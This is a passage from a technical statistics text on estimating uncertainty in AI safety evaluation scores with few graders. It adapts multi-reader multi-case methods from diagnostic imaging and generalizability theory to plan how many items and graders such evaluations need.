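With one grader, the data contain no information about the grader variance σ²_g. Every bootstrap resample contains the same grader, and a Bayesian model's posterior for σ²_g is the same as its prior. The items-only interval holds only for that grader's verdicts. To generalize to other graders, the evaluator has to take the grader variance from another study and say so. With 200 items, a grader standard deviation of 3 points would give an interval half-width of about 8 points, and one of 10 points would give about 20.

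**With two or three graders**, an estimate is possible but nearly worthless on its own. An interval of 65 points either side of a 20% score excludes almost nothing, and that width is accurate, because two very different graders reveal little about the rest. It is more informative to publish each grader's rate alongside the interval, and to spend any remaining budget on a third or fourth grader before adding items. In the table, going from two graders to four reduces the half-width from 65 points to 15.

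With four to ten graders, the Satterthwaite interval is the simplest reasonable choice for a complete table, and the parametric bootstrap-t is a good check on it. A Bayesian interval is useful if the evaluator has real prior evidence about how much such graders differ, or reports results for both a tight and a wide prior. The pigeonhole bootstrap and two-way clustering are risky with this few graders, because their intervals can be too narrow with no sign of it in the output.

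With 30 or more graders, as in a crowdsourced study, the multiplier is close to 2 and the methods largely agree, so the evaluator can choose for convenience. The pigeonhole bootstrap handles incomplete tables and complicated statistics such as rankings, while two-way clustering suits regressions that adjust for features like answer length.

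## Methods from diagnostic imaging

Radiology researchers worked with small panels of graders long before language models existed. To test whether a new kind of scan shows a disease more clearly than the current one, they have several doctors read the same patients' scans under both methods and compare how well the doctors tell sick patients from healthy ones. Other doctors will use the scans on other patients, so the result should hold for them too. Researchers call this a *multi-reader multi-case* (MRMC) study, with the doctors as readers and the patients as cases.

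The panels are about as large as is feasible for AI evaluators. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 patients with the disease, and a similar number without it. A systematic review, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found a median of six readers per study, with fewer than ten in 69% of studies.

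### Accuracy and the area under the curve

A radiologist usually rates each scan on a scale, for instance from 1 (definitely healthy) to 5 (definitely diseased). If researchers count every rating of 3 or more as a positive result, they get a rate of correct detections and a rate of false alarms. A stricter cutoff lowers both. The *ROC curve* plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff, and the *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises it in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a doctor who guesses and 1 for one who separates the two groups perfectly.

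A harmful rate is an average of separate item scores, so an evaluator can put the ratings in a table and calculate the variance components directly. But an AUC compares patients with each other, so no single patient has an AUC. Hillis explains in a seminar note that this is why researchers can't simply fit an ordinary mixed model with random readers and patients. A study with five readers and two imaging methods produces only ten AUCs, however many patients took part.

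In the 1980s, researchers estimated the variance between patients by splitting them into groups, such as 60 patients into three sets of 20, and comparing the groups' AUCs. To measure a doctor's inconsistency, they had the doctor read the scans again. Chakraborty recalls in *Chapter 16 DBM method background* that the estimates were based on very few numbers, and that one follow-up study produced negative variance estimates.

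### Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz: pseudovalues

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) found a way to give every patient a separate score. Their method uses the *jackknife*, which recalculates a statistic with one case left out at a time. For each reader and imaging method, the *pseudovalue* of case i is

pseudovalue = n_i × AUC − (n_i − 1) × (AUC without case i)

Suppose a reader has an AUC of 0.900 on 114 patients. Leaving out a patient whom the reader rated correctly lowers the AUC to 0.899, so that patient's pseudovalue is 114 × 0.900 − 113 × 0.899, or about 1.01. Leaving out a patient whom the reader got badly wrong raises the AUC to 0.905, which gives a pseudovalue of about 0.34. The pseudovalue therefore measures how much each patient contributed to the reader's accuracy. With five readers, two imaging methods and 200 patients, the ten AUCs become 2,000 pseudovalues.

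For a harmful rate, each answer's pseudovalue equals its rating. If a grader marks 10 of 100 answers as harmful, leaving out one of those 10 answers gives a rate of 9/99, and its pseudovalue is 100 × 0.10 − 99 × 9/99 = 1. An AI evaluator who applies this method to harmful rates is therefore fitting the crossed model described earlier.

The second step is an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with the imaging method as a fixed effect and readers and cases as random effects. If s stands for the imaging method instead of the AI system, the test statistic is

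F = MS_s / (MS_sg + MS_si − MS_sig)

If the two methods are equally accurate, the numerator and denominator of F have the same expected value, so F is usually near 1. A large F is evidence of a real difference in accuracy. Like MS_i + MS_g − MS_rem in the variance of a single score, the denominator adds the mean squares for the two sources of error and subtracts the part that both contain.

Several hundred studies have used the method, but statisticians have criticised its foundations. Analysis of variance assumes that different patients' pseudovalues are independent, but each patient's rating affects every pseudovalue. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, repeats Hillis's verdict that the method "works" without a firm statistical basis, and adds that it works only for AUCs calculated directly from the ratings. The criticism doesn't apply to harmful rates, because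 their pseudovalues are the original ratings.

### Obuchowski and Rockette: correlated errors

Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) avoided pseudovalues and modelled the AUCs themselves. If A_sg is the AUC of reader g with imaging method s, their model is

A_sg = μ + S_s + G_g + (SG)_sg + ε_sg

The first four terms are the overall mean, the effect of the imaging method, the reader's general skill, and the reader's particular advantage with one method. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) explains that the error ε_sg comes from the choice of patients and from the reader's inconsistency between readings. These errors are correlated, contrary to the assumption of ordinary analysis of variance, because all the readers saw the same patients, and an unusually easy set of patients raises every AUC.

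The model has three covariances between errors, which differ in what the two AUCs share besides the patients. The last column gives the equivalent of each covariance for a harmful rate, using the variance components from the crossed model.

| Covariance | What the two scores share | Value for a harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Cases and reader | (σ²_i + σ²_ig)/n_i |
| Cov2 | Cases and imaging method | (σ²_i + σ²_si)/n_i |
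| Cov3 | Cases only | σ²_i/n_i |

Chakraborty recounts the imaging scientist Robert Wagner's analogy for why such correlations help a comparison. If someone on shore measures the mast heights of two neighbouring boats in rough water, each height varies wildly, but the difference between them stays nearly constant because the same wave lifts both boats.

Researchers can estimate the covariances with the jackknife or the bootstrap. They then calculate the mean squares from the AUCs and test the difference with

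F = MS_s / [MS_sg + n_g × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

The variance of the difference between two imaging methods is the denominator multiplied by 2/n_g. For harmful rates, Cov2 − Cov3 is σ²_si/n_i, and the expected value of MS_sg is σ²_sg + (σ²_sig + σ²_e)/n_i. Substituting these gives the variance derived earlier for the difference between two systems, with one rating per grader and answer. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, note that the Obuchowski-Rockette and pseudovalue analyses are equivalent for crossed designs if both use the same AUCs and jackknife covariances.

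### Hillis's degrees of freedom

The original Obuchowski-Rockette test used (n_s − 1)(n_g − 1) degrees of freedom, where n_s is the number of imaging methods and n_g is the number of readers. With two methods and five readers, that is 4. Chakraborty tried the test on 2,000 simulated studies in which the imaging methods did not differ. It found no difference in any of them, whereas a test at the 5% level should wrongly find one in about 100, give or take 20.

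The original rule treated the whole denominator as if it came from a few readers, but most of it can come from the covariances, which researchers estimate from many patients. With three readers, the rule gives 2 degrees of freedom, and a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to count as significant. If patients cause nearly all the error, chance produces a difference that large about once in 60,000 studies. The rule also affected planning. Wagner told Chakraborty that the published sample-size tables required so many readers and cases that he doubted a practical study was possible.

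When Chakraborty described the failed simulation to Hillis around 2004, Hillis suggested a different formula:

df = [MS_sg + n_g × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]² / {MS_sg² / [(n_s − 1)(n_g − 1)]}

This is Satterthwaite's approximation with the covariances treated as known. The degrees of freedom rise when patients cause most of the error, because the numerator is then much larger than MS_sg², and stay at the original value when readers cause nearly all of it. With this change, the test rejected 5% of the time in Chakraborty's simulations. The correction also helped the pseudovalue method, whose own rule occasionally produced extremely wide intervals. Hillis (2007), in *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods*, points out that the two methods can have the same test statistic and still lead to different conclusions because their degrees of freedom differ.

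For a single score in the running example, with 200 items and four graders, the corresponding version of Hillis's formula gives 19 degrees of freedom and the general Satterthwaite formula gives 18. Both give a half-width of 6.0 points. Both can still give an interval narrower than the items-only one if the graders happen to agree closely.

### The Van Dyke study

Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with a study by Carolyn Van Dyke. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. Each radiologist rated every patient from 1 to 5 on two kinds of MRI, still images (spin-echo) and moving images (cinematic). The average AUC was 0.941 for spin-echo and 0.897 for cinematic, a difference of 0.044.

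The variance of the error in one AUC was 0.00080. The correlation between errors was 0.429 for different readers using the same imaging method (Cov2) and 0.298 for different readers using different methods (Cov3). Cov2 − Cov3 is therefore 0.00080 × 0.131, or about 0.000105, and multiplying by five readers gives 0.00052. The published confidence interval implies that MS_sg was about 0.00055. The rest follows from the formulas:

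denominator = 0.00055 + 0.00052 = 0.00107

standard error = √(2/5 × 0.00107) = 0.021

df = 4 × (0.00107/0.00055)² ≈ 15

The multiplier for 15 degrees of freedom is 2.13, so the interval extends 0.044 on either side of the difference, from just below 0 to 0.088. The p-value is 0.0517, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With the original 4 degrees of freedom, the interval would have been about 30% wider and the p-value about 0.10.

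A p-value this close to 0.05 is weak evidence either way. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the interval, and the one here includes both no difference and a difference of 0.08, which a hospital might consider important. They describe this as the outcome researchers most want to avoid, because it doesn't show whether the difference matters or is negligible.

### Three possible claims

The Van Dyke analysis treats both readers and patients as random. Imaging researchers can also treat either one as fixed, and the choice determines which readers and patients the result applies to. The table shows the p-value that the published estimates imply for each choice. It also shows Hillis and Schartz's calculations of how many patients a new five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

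| Random | Fixed | The result applies to | p-value | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and patients | Neither | Similar readers and similar patients | 0.052 | 213 |
| Patients | Readers | These five readers with similar patients | about 0.02 | 126 |
| Readers | Patients | Similar readers with these patients | about 0.04 | 166 |

Both narrower claims are statistically significant, but the broad one is not. Treating the readers as fixed reduces the number of patients needed by 41%, because the analysis no longer has to account for other radiologists who might prefer the other kind of scan.

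In the last row, the number of patients matters even though they aren't treated as a sample, because each reader is somewhat inconsistent from one reading to the next, and this inconsistency averages out over more patients. Nobody in the study read the scans twice, so the program can't measure the inconsistency and uses an upper limit instead, which makes 166 a cautious figure. The analysis with fixed patients also has only 4 degrees of freedom.

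If both readers and patients are treated as random, a study with six readers needs 170 patients and one with eight needs 134. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. The estimates from the Van Dyke data imply that a three-reader study would detect the difference only about 60% of the time, even with unlimited patients. A fixed number of graders limits an AI evaluation in the same way, even with unlimited items.

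Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for claims about readers in general, on the practical grounds that four or five readers are more likely to look like a representative sample than two or three. With fewer than four, they recommend treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusions to those readers. This is a reasonable choice on a small budget if researchers state the limit, but Hillis and Schartz complain that published studies all too often don't state which populations their conclusions cover.

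Their program also plans *noninferiority* studies, which test whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Developers often want to show this in safety evaluations, where the concern is whether a new model is more harmful than its predecessor. The developer sets a margin in advance, for example 2 percentage points, and the new model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in its harmful rate is below that margin. In the earlier comparison with 2,000 shared items and four shared graders, the interval extends 3.1 points either side, so two systems with identical observed rates would fail the test at a 2-point margin, although they would pass with the items-only interval, which extends 1.4 points.

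### Gallas: counting what two comparisons share

Gallas (2006) calculated the variance without fitting a model to the AUCs. The average AUC is a *U-statistic*, an average over every combination of one reader, one diseased patient and one healthy patient. Each combination scores 1 if the reader rated the diseased patient higher, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. The variance of an average depends on the covariances between its parts, and two combinations are independent if they have no reader or patient in common. Gallas therefore grouped the pairs of combinations by what they share. They can share any one of the three elements, any two, or all three, which makes seven groups, each with its own variance term.

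The variance of a harmful rate needs only three terms, because two ratings can share an item, a grader or both. Their sum equals the crossed model's variance with one rating per cell. Gallas's approach handles missing ratings easily, since the analyst counts the pairs of each kind in the data. It also estimates the variance without assuming normal distributions, although the multiplier for the interval still needs an approximation.

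The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the method in free software called iMRMC. Gallas's *Multi-Reader, Multi-Case Analysis Methods (ROC, Agreement, and Other Metrics)*, the manual for the R version, describes functions that accept incomplete designs and convert ratings to yes/no decisions at a chosen cutoff. The main functions require a true diagnosis for every case, which a safety evaluation normally lacks. An evaluator can instead use the function laWRBM, which needs no diagnoses. It computes the difference between each reader's scores for the same case under two imaging methods, then analyses the differences, treating readers and cases as random. With AI systems in place of imaging methods, this is the paired comparison described earlier. However, the function's confidence interval uses the multiplier 1.96, so an evaluator with few graders should use only the function's variance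 estimate and apply a *t* multiplier.

Yes/no ratings can be analysed without software written for imaging. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), a study of doctors who read scans with and without AI help, used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for AUCs but generalised linear mixed models for the doctors' yes/no decisions. The logistic model with crossed effects is a generalised linear mixed model.

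Hillis showed that Gallas's method can give a negative variance estimate for the difference between two similar imaging methods. Its test statistic is the same as that of the Obuchowski-Rockette method, but without the rule that replaces a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. When two imaging methods are nearly identical, the true value of Cov2 − Cov3 is close to zero, so its estimate is often negative and can make the variance estimate negative too. In Hillis's simulations, this happened at nontrivial rates even when the methods were similar but not nearly identical. A developer who compares a model with a minor update of it faces the same risk and should use the version with the rule.

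### Split-plot designs

In a crossed study, every reader interprets every scan, which takes a lot of expensive reader time. A *split-plot* design randomly divides readers and patients into blocks. Each reader interprets the scans of every patient in their block, under both imaging methods, and no scans from other blocks.

Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, tested three ways of analysing split-plot data, including modified versions of the Obuchowski-Rockette and Gallas methods. In simulations, all three had error rates and coverage close to the intended values, and they detected real differences about equally often. The table lists some of the designs the paper compared, with their efficiency relative to the two-block design.

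| Design | Readers | Patients | Readings in total | Readings per reader | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Two blocks | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Three blocks | 9 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Four blocks | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Crossed | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 1.16 |

The two-block design is about 20% more efficient than the crossed design with the same readers and the same number of readings. It covers twice as many patients, so the variance between patients has less effect. The four-block design is more efficient than a crossed study with twice as many readings, partly because the four-block design also has twice as many readers.

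Using blocks requires more patients with a confirmed diagnosis. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proves the gain in precision mathematically and presents the choice as a trade-off between the cost of readings and the cost of confirmed cases. For an AI evaluation with human graders, the trade-off usually favours blocks, because another prompt and answer cost very little compared with an expert's time, and no one has to confirm a diagnosis.

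Blocks are less helpful with very few graders, because the analysis can estimate grader variance only from differences between graders in the same block. Four graders provide 3 degrees of freedom for that estimate in a single block, but only 2 when split into two blocks of two. The next table applies Hillis's approach to the running example, with 800 ratings in every design.

| Design | Graders | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points either side) |
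|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 4 | 200 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Two blocks of two | 4 | 400 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Crossed | 8 | 100 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Four blocks of two | 8 | 400 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

With four graders, blocks reduce the standard error by a sixth, but the larger multiplier cancels most of the gain. With eight graders, blocks narrow the interval by about a third. In the crossed design, doubling the number of graders for the same 800 ratings widens the interval, because it halves the number of items and most of the variance in this example comes from items.

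Giving each imaging method its own readers is inefficient, and is a separate decision from the choice of blocks. Using the Van Dyke estimates, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a crossed study could reach 80% power with eight readers and 134 patients, for 2,144 readings. A study with separate readers for each method would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings, with about the same number of patients. An AI developer has the same disadvantage when comparing a new model's score with last year's if different people graded the two models.

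### How far the analogy holds

The formulas carry over to AI evaluation if the terms correspond as follows.

| Diagnostic imaging | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Case (a patient) | Item |
| Reader (a doctor) | Grader |
| Imaging method, also called "modality" or "test" | System |
| Average AUC of the readers | Harmful rate |
| Reference standard, such as a biopsy | Usually none |

The last row shows the main difference. In an imaging study, researchers establish who is ill before they assess the doctors who read the scans. One common approach, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, is to use a panel of independent experts separate from those doctors. The study then measures how well the doctors perform with the scan, so they are part of what it measures. The same is true of AI products for doctors. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*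 notes that developers often test these products with clinicians using them, especially products meant to assist clinical decisions.

An imaging study should include the full range of doctors who will use the scan, because differences between radiologists affect real patients. A study that left out weaker radiologists would overstate how well the scan works in ordinary hospitals. In a safety evaluation, however, the grader is the measuring instrument, and a chatbot's answer about explosives is equally dangerous whoever grades it. Replacing a careless grader improves the measurement, so the population of graders should include only those whose judgement the evaluator would accept.

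Severity also matters much less in imaging than in safety evaluations. If a radiologist raises every rating by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order, whereas a stricter safety grader raises the harmful rate. Estimates of reader variance from AUC studies therefore leave out most of what the grader main effect measures, and an evaluator can't use them to plan a safety evaluation. The formulas and the degrees of freedom still apply, because they depend on which ratings share graders and items.

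### A closer parallel from pathology

Some medical studies have no reference standard other than the readers' opinions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) examines an AI program that detects cell nuclei in images of breast tumours. The data come from only five patients and contain the program's yes/no decision at 1,144 locations, along with labels from five readers. Olayinka estimated how often the program would agree with a future qualified reader, rather than treating a consensus as the truth. This is close to a safety evaluation, where the evaluator wants to know how another acceptable grader would judge a fixed set of answers.

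The readers had labelled the images twice, first on their own and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. Their agreement with the program was 54.7% both times, but 19.6% of the individual comparisons changed between agreement and disagreement. The average stayed the same because the changes were almost equally common in each direction (515 and 503). Similarly, an AI evaluator who tests new grading instructions and finds the same harmful rate as before could miss that graders had changed their minds about a fifth of the answers.

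The iMRMC software gave a 95% interval of −2.3 to 2.4 percentage points for the difference between the two conditions. A Bayesian model of the readers gave a much narrower interval, −0.3 to 0.1, largely because it treated the 1,144 locations as fixed. Neither interval proves that the suggestions had no effect. The readers always worked without suggestions first, so experience could have hidden an effect.

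The level of agreement was far less certain than the difference between conditions. For the condition without suggestions, the reader model estimated agreement at 52.8% (interval 52.2% to 53.5%). A second model, which assumed that some nuclei are easier for both people and the program to detect, estimated 57.9% (56.7% to 59.1%). The two intervals don't overlap, and neither contains the observed 54.7%. Across all the assumptions Olayinka tried, including leaving out one patient at a time, estimates of agreement ranged from 41% to 65%, while the estimated difference between conditions stayed within about 1 point of zero.

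This matches the distinction between absolute and relative error in AI evaluations, where shared graders cancel out of a comparison but not out of a single score. In both fields, the cancellation can fail when the effect of the readers or graders differs between the things being compared. Olayinka simulated data in which the link between the readers' labels and the program's decisions differed between the two conditions, much like a system-by-grader interaction. Both Bayesian models' estimates of the difference were then off by more than 2 points, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

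## Generalizability theory and the number of graders needed

Examination boards have the same problem as hospitals. A student's essay mark depends on which question the student answered and which teacher marked it, but the board wants a result that would hold for other questions and teachers. Educational researchers developed *generalizability theory* for this purpose. It uses the same variance components as the crossed model and adds a way to plan the examination. Researchers estimate the components in one study, then use them to calculate how many questions and raters the real examination needs.

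### The theory of Cronbach and colleagues

Older test theory treats a score as a true score plus one random error, so it can't separate the error due to questions from the error due to raters. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser separated the two in a 1963 article. Shavelson and Webb call it the first article on the subject in their review of the field, *Generalizability Theory*. The three set out the full theory in a 1972 book with Harinder Nanda. Recent papers on AI graders mostly cite a later textbook, Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

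In *Generalizability Theory*, a short teaching module, Brennan (1992) explains the theory's terms using the example of an invented investigator who wants to measure how well people write. The people are the *object of measurement*, and the scores should reveal differences among them. In a safety evaluation, the object of measurement is the system. A *facet* is a set of similar measurement conditions, such as essay prompts or raters. The facets of a safety evaluation are its items and graders.

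Smith defines her own *universe of admissible observations*, which contains every prompt and every rater she would accept. She might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while a colleague prefers high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but her results may be of little use to the colleague. Anand's sets of six and nine judges are universes in this sense.

A *G-study* (G for generalizability) collects ratings from a sample of prompts and raters and estimates the variance components. A *D-study* (D for decision) uses those estimates to calculate the error of any proposed design without new data. Brennan recommends a crossed G-study with many prompts and raters. Crossed ratings let the investigator predict the error of a nested design, but nested ratings can't be used to predict the error of a crossed design because they mix a rater's general severity with the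 rater's reaction to particular prompts.

### Relative and absolute error

The theory is the source of the distinction, mentioned earlier, between *relative error*, which affects the differences between systems, and *absolute error*, which affects the level of a score. Anand's analysis of model judges uses relative error, because it compares systems with each other. If the components shared by all systems are kept apart from the system-specific ones, the variances are

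relative error variance = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sg/n_g + σ²_sig/(n_i n_g) + σ²_e/(n_i n_g n_r)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + σ²_i/n_i + σ²_g/n_g + σ²_ig/(n_i n_g)

Each has its own coefficient, which compares the error with σ²_s, the variance of the systems' true harmful rates:

generalizability coefficient, Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient, Φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + absolute error variance)

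In Smith's example, the variance between people is 0.25. With three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, so Eρ² is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68. If she keeps the same three prompts and generalises only to other raters, Eρ² rises to 0.88, because people's particular strengths on those prompts then count as real differences.

With 200 items and four graders, the running example has a relative error variance of 0.0003 and an absolute error variance of 0.000825. If the systems' true harmful rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, σ²_s is 0.0025, which gives an Eρ² of 0.89 and a Φ of 0.75.

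Eρ² is suitable for ranking systems that share items and graders, because the graders' general severity cancels out. Judging a system against a safety threshold requires Φ. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, also recommends Φ for comparing scores across studies that used different grading prompts.

Even Φ doesn't answer a regulator's question about one system, though, because it depends on how much other systems differ. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, describes a version that includes the pass mark λ:

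Φ(λ) = [σ²_s + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²_s + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

Φ(λ) rises as the average score μ moves away from the pass mark, where decisions are easier. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026, not the Zhu of *CyclicJudge*) shows that Φ(λ) should not be read as the probability of a correct decision. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-point checklists, 90% to 96% of its pass-or-fail decisions were correct, depending on the pass mark, while Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for a grader that never made a mistake, Φ(λ) was 0.54 to 0.68, because the index treats the checklist points as a sample and counts that sampling as error. A regulator should therefore use the absolute standard error, which is 2.9 points in the running example, and the interval based on it.

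### How to divide 800 ratings

Suppose an evaluator can collect 800 ratings of one system and wants to estimate its harmful rate. The table gives D-study results for the running example, where σ²_i is 0.10, σ²_g is 0.001, and the interaction and residual together have a variance of 0.06. The intervals use Hillis's degrees of freedom.

| Items | Graders | Standard error | 95% interval (points either side) |
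|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0.0346 | No estimate |
| 400 | 2 | 0.0287 | 12.0 |
| 267 | 3 | 0.0280 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.0287 | 6.0 |
| 160 | 5 | 0.0300 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.0346 | 6.8 |

To find the best split, replace n_g with 800/n_i in the variance of the score:

variance = σ²_i/n_i + σ²_g n_i/800 + 0.06/800

The last term is the same for every split. The first falls as the number of items rises, while the second grows because each grader then has more items to rate and the evaluator can afford fewer graders. Setting the derivative to zero gives

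n_i = √(800 σ²_i/σ²_g) = √(800 × 0.10/0.001) ≈ 283

which leaves 2.8 graders. At the optimum, the ratio of items to graders equals the ratio of their variances, here 100 to 1. Both numbers grow with the square root of the budget, so an evaluator with four times as many ratings should double the items and double the graders.

The interval is narrowest with four or five graders, which is slightly different from the number that minimizes the standard error. Two graders and four graders give the same standard error, but the interval is twice as wide with two because its multiplier is larger.

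The best split also depends on the decision. For a comparison of two systems with 800 ratings each, the relevant components are σ²_si = 0.04 and σ²_sg = 0.0002. Most of the graders' severity cancels out in the comparison, so the standard error is lowest with √(800 × 0.04/0.0002) = 400 items and two graders. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for 200 items and four graders.

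These calculations can be no more accurate than the G-study's estimates. A G-study with four graders is consistent with a standard deviation of severity anywhere from 1.1 to 13 points. Over that range, the best number of graders for 800 ratings goes from one to about 12. Four graders and 200 items is a fairly safe compromise, because its standard error is at most about 1.4 times the best possible value. With a single grader, the standard error could be 2.4 times the best possible value.

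Running the same grader repeatedly is usually a poor use of the budget. Kishore shows this with simulated ratings of English learners' written requests. One model with one prompt wording gives an Eρ² of 0.74, and running it five times raises that only to 0.78. Two models with two wordings each give 0.88 with only four calls per answer. The five runs agree closely (Krippendorff's α is about 0.93), so an evaluator who checked only that agreement would think the single model was reliable enough.

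Anand's D-study of real ratings supports this. On MT-Bench questions, the best design for 120 calls used 30 questions and four judges, and the best for 1,080 calls used 108 questions and ten judges. A single run per judge was best at every budget Anand examined. These designs use about ten questions per judge, far fewer than in the running example, because Anand's judges differed more in how they ranked the systems. With model graders, as Messing points out, an extra item, grader or repeat only adds API calls, so the evaluator can trade them against each other freely.

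### The limit set by a single grader

With one grader and one run per answer, the relative error variance is

σ²_sg + (σ²_si + σ²_sig + σ²_e)/n_i

More items shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. The generalizability coefficient therefore can't exceed

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sg)

however many items the evaluator adds. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 5 points between systems, the limit is 0.0025/0.0027, or 0.93. The table shows how the number of items needed grows as the target approaches that limit.

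| Target Eρ² | Items needed, one grader | Items needed, two graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 188 | 115 |
| 0.90 | 1,029 | 338 |
| 0.92 | 4,600 | 511 |
| 0.93 | Impossible | 681 |

For a target of 0.92, the second grader reduces the total from 4,600 ratings to 1,022.

Older test theory does not account for this limit because it has only one error term. Its *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts that doubling the number of prompts would raise the reliability of Smith's writing test from 0.74 to 0.85. Brennan calculates that the true figure is 0.82, because extra prompts do not reduce the error from raters who favour particular writers.

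Using only one grader also limits the differences an evaluation can detect. Even with unlimited items, two systems must differ by at least 1.96 × √(2σ²_sg), or 3.9 percentage points in the example, to be significantly different at the 5% level. Anand acknowledges that the algebra is standard, but σ²_sg had not previously been measured on benchmarks that developers use.

### Anand's measurements

Anand tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. Nine judge models each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, producing about 350,000 judgments. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, plus a fourth set that Anand selected because the systems' scores on those items differed a lot. All four sets measure the general quality of answers, not their safety, so the results show how large the problem can be but can't replace a G-study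 of harmfulness ratings.

The table gives the single-judge limit for all nine judges and for the six current models that Anand treats as the main universe. It also gives the number of judges needed to reach an Eρ² of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 items and three repeats.

| Items from | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six judges | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
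| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

With the nine judges, a single judge can't reach 0.8 on any of the four sets, but with the six, one judge is enough on three of them. Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench however many questions are used, but the 95% interval for that limit runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be on either side of 0.8. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they come from only 17 items.

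Anand also checked the assumption that averaging k judges divides σ²_sg by k. He combined judges at random into groups of two or three and found that the remaining variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. The formula therefore works for a panel that publishes only its average score.

The grading instructions had a large effect. Anand's main study used one general rubric for everything. Anand then regraded MT-Bench with the benchmark's own template, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges, the share of variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Reference answers may have helped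 most with the mathematics and coding questions, and most safety prompts have nothing comparable.

The limit was higher still when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared each of 12 systems with the same baseline model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. For the 11 systems with complete data, the limit was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Anand infers that the low limits come from scoring answers one at a time, not from using model judges. This is plausible, since choosing the better of two answers is easier than scoring either one. But the systems and judges differed from those in the main study, and the six current judges had already reached 0.929 with ordinary scores, so the true gain may be much smaller than the difference between 0.600 and 0.986 suggests.

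Pairwise comparison also introduces *position bias*. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel out unless the evaluator runs every comparison in both orders. And a pairwise result can't show whether a system meets a safety threshold. Two systems would win about equally often against each other whether both gave harmful answers half the time or almost never.

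### Weak systems can inflate the coefficient

All these coefficients have σ²_s in the numerator, so an evaluator can raise them by including a very bad system. Suppose ten systems have harmful rates close to 20%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 200 items and four graders, Eρ² is 0.57. Adding an eleventh system with no safety training and a harmful rate of 90% raises Eρ² to about 0.99, although the first ten are no easier to rank.

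Zhu produced the same effect in simulations of a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. Zhu measured reliability with KR-20, which Brennan shows is the estimate of Eρ² for yes/no ratings with one facet. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the graded answers differed in quality.

The 42 systems in Anand's data ranged from 2024 models to the current frontier. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected items and from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. Only Arena-Hard still separated the systems well, with a share of 15.7%. A single judge would put neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, hardly better than chance.

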